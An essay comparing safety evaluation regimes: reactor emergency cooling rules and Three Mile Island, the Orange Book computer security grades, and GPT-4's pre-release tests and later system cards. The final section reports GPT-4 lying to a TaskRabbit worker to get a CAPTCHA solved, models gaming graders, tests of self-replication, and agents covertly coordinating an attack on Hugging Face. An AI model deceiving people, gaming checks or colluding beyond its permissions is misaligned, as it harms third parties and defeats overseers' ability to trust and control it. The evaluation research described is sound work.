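- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee all received the analysis.
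- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- An NRC inspector raised the problem within the agency for about five months without result. The inspector finally reached two of the commissioners a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

None of these warnings led to new instructions for operators. The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event under the heading "valve malfunction", but it left out the operators' interference with the pumps, which was more important than the equipment failure.

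### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, equipment faults at the plant's second reactor raised the pressure in the cooling system. The relief valve opened as designed, then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it was shut.

The emergency pumps started automatically. As at Davis-Besse, the water level in the pressuriser was high, and the operators feared the system was filling up completely. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. The leak continued for over two hours, and much of the core was out of the water for long periods.

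The damage went far beyond the limits in 10 CFR 50.46. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 44 to 63 percent of the zirconium in the cladding had oxidized, while the rule's hydrogen limit allows only about 1 percent of the cladding to react. Parts of the fuel may have exceeded 4,000 °F. When the plant was licensed, its owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to become significant after a large break. In this accident the break was much smaller, but hydrogen burned or exploded inside the containment building within 10 hours.

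NRC inspectors concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. This is probably true, but the operators did not know for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, and the procedures were misleading. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and ignored warnings. It also blamed a "preoccupation" with large breaks for the belief that lesser accidents needed little analysis.

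### How much the severe standard case protected people

The strict cooling rules still did some good, because safety margins designed for an extreme accident also helped in one that nobody had planned for. According to the Kemeny Commission, the emergency cooling system at Three Mile Island would have prevented damage to the core, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left it alone. Containment also worked. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system.

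Another fair defence is that no review can list every accident in advance. The large break was a reasonable place to start in 1971, given the larger reactors and the new doubts about containment. But Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that people had already analysed and predicted accidents like the one in 1979. He meant this as reassurance that the accident gave no new reason to fear reactors, but it also means that regulators cannot claim ignorance of such accidents.

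Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether a better alternative was known, feasible and worth its cost. A full analysis of every combination of small faults might not have met that test in 1974, when the methods were new. Clear instructions to operators after the Davis-Besse incident would have met it. They would have cost very little, while the Kemeny Commission expected the Three Mile Island accident to cost at least $1 billion.

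### Repairs since 1979

After the accident, according to NRC material on its history, the agency put much more emphasis on operator training, "human factors" (how people and machines work together), severe accidents that start with small failures, and plants' operating records. These changes addressed the main blind spots without changing the cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, for which the eCFR lists no amendment between 1974 and 1988.

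The 1988 amendment followed what the NRC (1988) called "considerable research" on emergency cooling since the original rule. It let companies calculate what would realistically happen in an accident, provided they checked their models against experiments, estimated the uncertainty, and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. The older method combines pessimistic assumptions without measuring how much margin they add, whereas the newer one lets engineers see where the margin is too large or too small.

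Companies could also keep using Appendix K, which is out of date in places. It still requires the draft decay-heat figures from 1971, although the industry has had a newer standard since 1994. It also lets some models use a 1963 heat-transfer formula under conditions where the formula can overstate how well the fuel is cooled. Models approved after 17 October 1988 may not do this, but older ones may until changes or corrections reduce their overall safety margin by at least 50 °F. The NRC presumably judged that pessimistic assumptions elsewhere made up for the error, and the exemption spared companies from redoing old analyses. But the result is close to lock-in, because companies don't have to switch to a better method even though everyone involved knows of one.

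The limits themselves have been harder to change. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, the NRC (2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found further ways cladding becomes brittle during a loss of coolant. The staff sent a draft final rule to the commissioners in March 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024, according to the NRC (2025), and in July 2026 the regulation still contained the 1974 figures. The lack of accidents since then is not very reassuring, because the large breaks for which these limits matter most are rare.

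Other proposals would relax the original standard. Risk-based methods, which the NRC calls "risk-informed", take account of how likely an accident is as well as how bad it would be. In 2005 the agency proposed a voluntary alternative of this kind in *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements*. It was still working on the idea in 2025, when Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* described draft guidance that would let NRC staff treat breaks at some locations as "beyond design basis", so that plants would not have to meet the full standard for them.

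Idaho National Laboratory (2026) supports going further. It found no documented case in which the conditions it studied had caused a complete break of this kind. It also cites pipe inspections and methods for showing that a pipe would leak detectably before it broke, which makes its case stronger than an appeal to a clean record alone. Such a record had made people overconfident before 1979. The laboratory acknowledges uncertainty about ageing and earthquakes. Relaxing the large-break analysis could also give engineers time to study more likely accidents, though they might not use it that way.

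In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, and draft guidance gives numerical thresholds for sorting accidents between the two. Companies could also propose their own risk-based criteria in place of existing requirements. The proposal responds to a 2025 executive order directing the agency to focus on "credible, realistic risks", and the NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion. The NRC had not finalized the proposal by late October.

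### Reactors that do not fit the rule

The 1974 rule applies to uranium oxide pellets in cylindrical tubes, or cladding, made of zircaloy or ZIRLO, two zirconium alloys. Some newer designs don't use this kind of fuel. In certain molten-salt reactors, for example, the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid, so there is no cladding to keep below 2,200 °F. The designers of such a reactor have to work out with the NRC which requirements apply, which need an exemption, and what evidence should replace those.

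The problem extends beyond cooling. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the main licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, are largely tailored to large light-water reactors. For example, under current rules, a company with a new type of reactor cannot set aside less money for dismantling the plant than the standard formula requires, even if its design would be cheaper to dismantle.

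In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). Although the agency finished more than a year before its deadline at the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), Part 53 came 52 years after the cooling rule.

Part 53 relies more on each applicant's own risk analysis and prescribes less about how to meet the safety standards. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. Existing plants therefore don't have to switch, but the first applicants under Part 53 face the uncertainty that Stern found among pioneers in medical devices, because a flexible rule specifies less about what evidence will be enough.

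Another new rule, which the NRC finalised in October 2026, may help to settle that. It lets companies support a commercial application with test data and analyses from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reports that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. But the tests chosen for a demonstration reactor could now shape the evidence for every commercial plant that follows its design.

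## The Orange Book: the first criteria for evaluating computer security

In August 1983, nine years after the reactor cooling rule, the US Department of Defense published its first computer security criteria, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. They became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover, and the department made them an official standard in December 1985. They graded operating systems, the software that controls a computer's files and programs, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Just as regulators had built the cooling rule around one kind of accident, the department built the criteria around one kind of computer, a large machine that many people shared, and concentrated on one kind of harm, the leaking of secrets.

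### Secrets on a shared computer

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so the military could protect secrets by locking the room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that different users' data was now in the same memory, and the operators could no longer see who was typing. The Air Force's airlift command, which mostly did unclassified work but sometimes flew secret missions, wanted to keep its secret data on computers that people without a security clearance also used.

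A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that nobody could build a secure shared computer with existing technology. The Air Force then commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson. Its 1972 report estimated that doing without such computers cost $100 million a year. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they tried, and new teams kept finding holes after the old ones were patched. Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", a part of the system that checks every attempt to reach data. The monitor had to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

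David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, developed a mathematical model of the rules the monitor had to enforce. In the model, every file has a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and every user has a clearance.

1. No read up: users and their programs may not read a file above the user's clearance.
2. No write down: a program that is reading a file at one level may not write to a file at a lower level.

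Offices already applied the first rule to paper documents, but the second deals with a danger that paper does not pose. Suppose an officer with secret clearance opens a secret war plan in a text editor that a spy has tampered with. The first rule allows this because the officer is cleared to read the plan. But the editor could quietly copy the plan into an unclassified file, where the spy, who has no clearance, could read it. The second rule blocks the copy, so nobody has to inspect every program for hidden malicious code.

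Real systems needed exceptions. For example, a program that manages a shared printer handles files at every level, so it must be allowed to break the second rule. Programs can also leak information without writing anything. If a secret program opens and closes an unclassified file in a pattern, an unclassified program that keeps trying to write to the file can read the pattern of blocked and successful attempts as ones and zeros. Engineers could slow these leaks, called covert channels, but could not remove them all.

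### Seven grades

The Air Force's research money ran out in 1976. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, then changed the government's strategy from paying for special secure systems to evaluating products that companies already sold. In 1981 the government set up an evaluation centre, later named the National Computer Security Center, inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

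The centre's staff disagreed about what form the criteria should take. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers choose from separate lists of requirements to suit each product's use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, replied that purchasing officers could not compare products described this way and needed a single scale. Schell won, according to the centre's chief scientist (Schaefer, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*). Schell also suggested illustrating each grade with real systems, and the first public draft, in May 1982, listed them.

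| Grade | Main additions | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed the higher grades) | None | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each person does and keeps deleted data out of new files | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry labels, and the system enforces Bell and LaPadula's rules for some users and files | A modified Honeywell mainframe system | 28 |
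| B2 | The rules cover everything, and developers look for covert channels | Multics, a time-sharing system | 6 |
| B3 | Evidence that the security code meets the Anderson panel's requirements | A redesign of Multics that nobody finished | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security model | Four systems, including Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

The last column adds up Lipner's yearly counts, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

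The centre dropped the examples before the final version, and several of them would have failed to earn the grade they were meant to illustrate. IBM's add-on, RACF, was an example for C2 but earned only a C1, and it was the only product ever given that grade. Lipner thinks this was because new files could contain deleted data, while Schaefer blames the record of users' actions, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off. One of the A1 examples, KVM, split a mainframe into several virtual computers. It met the requirements for structure and proof but could not tell apart the people sharing one virtual computer, so by Schaefer's account it would have received a D.

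The FDA based its retinal rule on a device that had already passed a trial. The Orange Book instead combined good features from several systems, most of them prototypes, and required every product at a given grade to have all of them. How well the features fitted together became clear only when companies tried to build such products.

### Rulings that added requirements

The centre evaluated products free of charge. A team of government and contract staff checked each product against every requirement of the grade its maker wanted. If it passed, the centre put it on a list that purchasing officers could consult. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) says that even at C2 the evaluators examined source code and detailed design documents, although Lipner notes that the published criteria required little design documentation at that grade. By the mid-1980s, evaluators had begun to insist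 on more documentation because they could not understand the products without it.

Much of the delay came from arguments about what words meant. C2 products had to control access to "named objects", for instance, and companies and evaluators disagreed about whether a channel between two programs was one. Even the people who had written the criteria disagreed with each other. The centre began to treat its rulings as precedents, and a ruling could take from weeks to years. According to Schaefer, these rulings always seemed to add requirements, a problem that became known as "criteria creep". Some companies abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. Precedent made this test stricter without anyone deciding that it should be, whereas a chain of 510(k) clearances could let standards slip a little at each step.

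After August 1983 the centre's management refused to revise the criteria, because it was trying to get the armed services and other agencies to accept them as an official standard. Schaefer describes defending requirements the staff knew to be flawed as "a painful and bitter pill". The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) promised regular reviews, but the centre dealt with new problems mainly through rulings and a growing set of guides, known as the Rainbow Series because each had a different colour.

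### How new versions kept an old rating

By the time a product received its rating, its maker was often selling a version several updates newer. Customers then had to choose between the rated version and the one with the latest fixes.

The centre responded with the Ratings Maintenance Phase (RAMP), which let a new version of a rated system keep its rating after a review of what had changed, without a full re-evaluation. RAMP covered only the lower grades, and during Schaefer's time at the centre the staff could not agree on how to extend it to B2 and above. At those grades the whole structure of the system matters, so it is harder to judge a change on its own.

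RAMP made ratings more useful, because an evaluation is of little use once the evaluated software is no longer sold. Some recent AI rules let developers reuse an earlier model's assessment for similar reasons. But a review of changes starts from the first evaluation's list of risks, so if the original evaluators ignored networks, a reviewer who checks only what has changed has no particular reason to consider them.

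### Four blind spots

The 1985 standard put "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". It gave much less attention to preventing improper changes to data, which computer scientists call protecting its integrity. Bell and LaPadula's two rules stop a program from writing to a lower level but not to a higher one, so a user with no clearance could overwrite a top secret file without breaking either rule.

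In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses worry more about this kind of damage than about leaks. A company loses more from a clerk who alters an invoice than from one who reads it. Clark and Wilson pointed out that accountants had long used two defences:

- People change records only through approved procedures that keep the accounts consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment appears in two places that must balance.
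- No one controls a whole transaction. The employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment for them.

Labels such as "secret" cannot express either of these defences. The computer would need a record of which people may use which program on which data. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held in response to this argument that October, with the National Computer Security Center among the sponsors. MITRE researchers had already modelled integrity in the early 1970s, but the Orange Book left it out, mainly because its military customers cared most about secrecy.

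They also knew about availability, keeping a system working when people need it. A 1979 MITRE proposal on which they based the grades devoted nearly a page to attacks that stop a system from working. The final criteria had no explicit requirement to resist such attacks, and other agencies complained about this before 1985. Schaefer defends the omission by saying that availability was still largely a research subject, and that popular methods for making systems reliable tended to create covert channels. If so, the authors faced a conflict between availability and secrecy, and chose secrecy.

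Networks were harder to add because the approach assumed a single computer with a single monitor. When computers exchange data, it is not always clear which is the "user" and which the "file". In 1987 the centre published the Trusted Network Interpretation, or Red Book, which kept the Orange Book's requirements and explained how to apply them to networks. Schaefer and others opposed publishing it, arguing that people knew far less about building secure networks than secure operating systems. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, shows the difficulty. It earned an A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation, but its developers left its encryption functions out of the security proof because including them was beyond the state of the art.

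Finally, the criteria missed ordinary programming mistakes. A product could have every feature that C2 required and still contain an error that let an attacker in. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing such errors in large numbers, and according to Lipner, evaluated products did no better than others. This is strong evidence against the lower grades but weaker evidence against the higher ones, which required a simpler and more carefully separated design. Schaefer maintains that a B2 system could resist large classes of attack, but so few customers bought one that this was never widely tested.

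### Windows NT without a network

Microsoft agreed in 1992 to have its new operating system, Windows NT, evaluated. Version 3.5 joined the list of evaluated products in mid-1995 with a C2 rating. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* calls NT Server a "network operating system", but says that the rating covered it as a stand-alone computer and that its networking functions were still being evaluated.

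The evaluators had used two Compaq computers with their floppy disk drives disabled, another condition of the rating that many buyers probably did not notice. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that a security consultant started an NT computer from a floppy disk in front of dozens of people at a conference in Washington. The consultant then read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace, because NT's defences were never running. Microsoft's head of NT certification said that the people who managed the computers were responsible for preventing this. That made sense for a mainframe in a locked room but was much less realistic for a PC on somebody's desk.

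The Defense Information Systems Agency was about to install NT on all 6,500 computers in a network. A contractor it had hired to review NT had warned that the floppy drive problem kept the system from providing the security that C2 required. The agency's chief information officer approved the installation anyway. She told Government Computer News, the trade paper that published the article, that she did not know of the report's conclusions and that "we look to NSA for authority on these matters."

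The Orange Book had warned against this mistake, stating that a product's rating did not approve it for use in any particular setting and that officials still had to assess the whole system where it would operate. The agency had paid for its own assessment, but the official had relied on the NSA's rating. Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that included networking in December 1999, more than four years after version 3.5 received a rating that excluded it.

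### "C2 by '92"

The Orange Book intended C2 as a starting point from which companies would quickly move on to B1, nicknamed "training wheels", and then to the grades above it.

Few customers wanted those products. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1. Digital Equipment Corporation began planning an A1 system in 1981 and had customers testing it by 1989, but it was a time-sharing system and many buyers had switched to individual workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because he did not think enough people would buy it. Slow evaluations and export restrictions made the problem worse, because a small market raised the price of each system, which kept the market small.

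In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The rule increased the supply of evaluated systems. Lipner counts 24 completed evaluations at all grades from 1984 to 1991, and 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. But the rule also helped make the Orange Book's starting point the industry's goal. In 1999 Microsoft described C2 as "widely acknowledged to be the highest evaluation rating" a general-purpose operating system could achieve, although Multics had earned the higher B2 rating in the 1980s.

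C2 still required useful features: individual logins, control over who can open a file, records of what users do, and protection against reading someone else's deleted data. These are now standard in operating systems. Most major vendors put their products through a C2 evaluation. Microsoft said it had designed NT from the beginning to meet C2, and the evaluators' report praised how uniformly NT protected different parts of the system.

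How much credit the Orange Book deserves is uncertain. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that users outside the military wanted similar functions anyway, so companies might have added them without a government test. The criteria probably made the functions arrive sooner and more complete, because an evaluator would refuse a rating if one was missing. Lipner leaves the question open but concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and companies into work on labels, formal models and documents that customers did not value. Lipner saw the process mostly from the companies' side. Schaefer, who worked on the other side, blames slow evaluations and a shortage of experienced people more than the grades themselves.

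### What the Common Criteria kept

The American centre evaluated only American companies' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, and several European governments adopted shared criteria called ITSEC, so a company that sold in both the United States and Europe had to pass two evaluations. In the late 1990s, an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both.

The Common Criteria kept the idea that governments should oversee independent evaluations of commercial products. It also kept the Orange Book's distinction between what a product's security features do and how much evidence there is that they work, but it let evaluators rate the two separately. The Orange Book had combined them in one grade, so a simple device with few features could not get a high grade however thoroughly its maker had proved it correct. Buyers who preferred a fixed set of requirements could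 still use one, now called a protection profile.

This was close to what Claybrook had proposed before the first draft, so a more flexible design was known from the start, though it may not have been a better one. Schaefer still thinks Schell was right to want a simple scale, because buyers struggle to compare products that meet slightly different profiles. But the purchasing officers it was meant for did not always use it well. One refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system on the grounds that only Multics qualified and the requirement would be unfair to competitors. Many other buyers demanded an A1 for computers that needed only a B1, and at least one demanded an A2, a grade that the authors had removed from the drafts.

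The Common Criteria also inherited the heavy documentation and the constant rulings. By 2005 some member countries were questioning whether this work made products safer, and they eventually decided that examining design documents in such detail brought no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the job the Orange Book was written for, were not worth their cost, and that it would test specific security functions instead.

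## GPT-4 in 2023: the evaluation before release and what later evaluations kept

Operating systems turned out to be too broad to evaluate as a whole at a reasonable cost, and general-purpose language models are broader still. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could draft a contract, explain a chemical reaction or write a computer program. It was a frontier model, meaning it was among the most capable of its time, and there was no agreed test for whether such a model was safe to release.

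OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to explain its tests and safeguards. The card describes the tests that OpenAI improvised for GPT-4. The most novel was probably a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather money without human help.

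### Twelve risk areas

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to search for ways GPT-4 could cause harm, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 experts and OpenAI's own staff examined 12 areas: hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups, disinformation, the spread of weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviours such as seeking power, interactions with other systems, economic impacts, acceleration (a faster and less careful race between developers) and overreliance on the model's answers.

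OpenAI built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on crime, which it could rerun on every new version. In many other areas, experts tried out the model and described what happened. Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. Security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at building attacks to exploit them. Such findings are useful for a first look, but a later evaluator cannot easily use them to judge whether a new model is more dangerous.

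OpenAI acknowledged that the experts mostly had academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. In a footnote, it also acknowledged that the list of areas might favour some points of view, and that admitting this did not prevent the bias.

### What ARC tested

To test for power-seeking, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and pass jobs to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut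 down.

ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks, including making plans, hiding traces on a server, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiring people online, and phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password).

In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. It needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC Evals, as the team was then called, later wrote that the story had received more attention than it expected. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker, though GPT-4 came up with the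 false excuse itself.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gaining resources. OpenAI reported that this result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on such tasks and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

Both limits concern elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. If elicitation is weak, a failure may reflect the evaluators' set-up rather than the model's ability. OpenAI acknowledged that judging the risk reliably would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

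### Twelve tasks and a warning

METR tested the released version later that year. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system capable of it could earn money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when something failed.

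METR built four agents, which are language models connected to programs that let them take actions. Three used GPT-4 and one used Claude, a model from Anthropic. Each agent attempted 12 tasks once. The simplest was finding a password in a set of files. The hardest included stealing a student's login with a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part) and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. METR chose tasks easier than surviving in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to survive there.

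Only nine runs succeeded, all on four of the simpler tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched someone else with the target's name, built an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a failure. While checking its work, it issued a command that would have shut it down if METR had not been running the real program elsewhere.

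The comparison between two versions of GPT-4 is more worrying. With nearly the same supporting program, the early version completed one of the 12 tasks and the released version completed four. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, and this ordinary training apparently also made it a better agent. ARC's test before release had therefore probably understated what the released model could do. The difference would not have changed the verdict, since the released version still failed eight tasks.

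Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, for example one trained with 100 times as much effective computing power, unless evaluators also tested those models during training. Better supporting programs, fine-tuning or larger models could each turn failure into success. Anyone who reused the method therefore knew from the start that a pass would not stay valid for long.

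### What the next system cards kept

GPT-4o, released in 2024, could handle speech as well as text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a score of 0 percent over 100 trials on the same kind of replication tasks. One task, loading an open-source language model onto a rented server, closely resembled ARC's. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who checked them found that the agent had not completed the task. In one case it had started a web server that never used the language model.

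Developers copied this test though no law required it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both built their own versions, and that OpenAI's o1 model failed both main tasks related to self-replication. According to the paper's title, the systems in its own experiments did self-replicate. The two results may not conflict, because making a copy is only one of the abilities in METR's definition.

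Other parts of the GPT-4 review became more rigorous. The informal comparison with search engines turned into an experiment in which experts and novices answered questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. Using that version addressed part of the elicitation problem, since refusals can mask a model's capabilities.

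The speech tests show how investment in tools can preserve a template. OpenAI used speech software to turn written test questions into audio, which let it keep its existing questions and scoring tools. It acknowledged that artificial voices might not represent real users, who speak in different tones, talk over each other or have background noise. OpenAI also tested for new problems that came with speech. GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which no written test could have revealed.

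By September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared, many of the risk areas were still there but the tests had changed.

| Area | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Comparison with GPT-3.5 | Errors in conversations where users had reported false statements |
| Harmful content | Requests for hate speech, self-harm advice or help with crime | Hard cases from real conversations, with separate tests for users under 18 |
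| Weapons | Experts' questions on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Eight biology tests, which also serve as indicators for chemical weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Experts' attempts to find flaws and write phishing emails | Rated "Critical": can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| Risky emergent behaviour | ARC's replication tasks | Breaking restrictions, deceiving users, sabotage |
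| Interactions with other systems | Chemistry tools and web search | Malicious instructions hidden in web pages, workplace software, messages from other agents |
| Monitoring | Not one of the 12 areas | Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning |

OpenAI also changed which dangers receive an overall rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o for persuasion and tested the model's autonomy. Astra's ratings cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

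At least one kind of test from 2024 was still in use in 2026, a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. GPT-4o scored 69 percent when OpenAI took the consensus of ten answers. Astra scored 63 percent, mainly because it refused so many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Astra's score rose to 90 percent, above the experts' 80 percent. The two models' original scores are not comparable, because the newer model's safety training meant that a low score no longer necessarily showed a lack of knowledge.

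OpenAI has been willing to drop tests that are no longer informative. It is retiring two of its three older tests of designing new biological agents and adding three others, and it is considering retiring two more tests that may have become too easy. A developer needs no one's permission to change its own tests, unlike a company that sells retinal software, which cannot change the FDA's special controls.

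### Why METR started measuring time

METR's first set had 12 tasks, eight of which no agent completed. A somewhat better model could therefore have received the same score, and the first success on one of those eight might have come without warning. Kinniment and colleagues suggested looking for tasks on which performance improves gradually, using enough of them to project a trend, and developing cheaper tests that evaluators could run more often.

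By the time METR tested GPT-4o, it had 86 tasks and was comparing models with people given different amounts of time. METR then made human working time the measure itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's time horizon is the length of task at which evaluators expect it to succeed at a given rate. If an agent completes 90 percent of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 50 percent of those that take two hours and 10 percent of those that take a day, its horizon at 50 percent reliability is two hours. A slightly better agent will have a slightly longer horizon, even if both fail every task that takes a week.

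When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it also retested models under the new set-up. It had more reason to do this than most evaluators, because it ran the whole series and wanted the trend to stay usable.

The time horizon still needs interpretation. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. A long horizon also doesn't prove that a model could survive on its own. METR designed its tasks to measure skills that a model would need for replication, such as programming and computer use, but a model could have those skills and still fail to earn money or get caught. Measuring time makes progress easier to see, but it is less directly linked to the danger ARC set out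 to test.

### Chatbots, agents and test set-ups

OpenAI wrote in the playbook that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, with an evaluator typing a question and judging the answer. The GPT-4 review only partly fits that description, because ARC tested an agent and another red teamer connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, a web search and a purchasing check. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale. The red teamer ordered one and received it at home, although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

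Evaluators in 2023 therefore knew that tools mattered, but they knew much less about how far the details of the set-up could change a result. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A score from a test like this is a minimum, because an attacker with more money might get better performance from the same model.

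The evidence is more mixed for tests of how safely models behave. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six leading models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of agent set-up. Two of the set-ups changed the average safety score by less than 1 percentage point, but the third lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 14.

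That third set-up splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the replies. It removed the multiple-choice options from most of the copies' instructions, so those copies were answering a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the gap does not show that the models became more or less safe.

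Results differed widely between models, which the averages did not show. On sycophancy, the third set-up lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing a model as a chatbot can therefore give a misleading result for a particular product, but the study does not support the claim that models become less safe whenever they act as agents. It also did not test dangerous capabilities such as hacking, where the AISI result suggests the set-up matters more.

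### Many agents at once

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 discussed the risk of AI systems interacting. In its example, several banks rely on the same model, make similar decisions and so create a risk to the whole financial system. ARC's agent could delegate work to copies of itself, but those copies shared a goal, and ARC's tasks did not test what happens when agents with separate jobs find each other.

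During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, according to an investigation METR published in August. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

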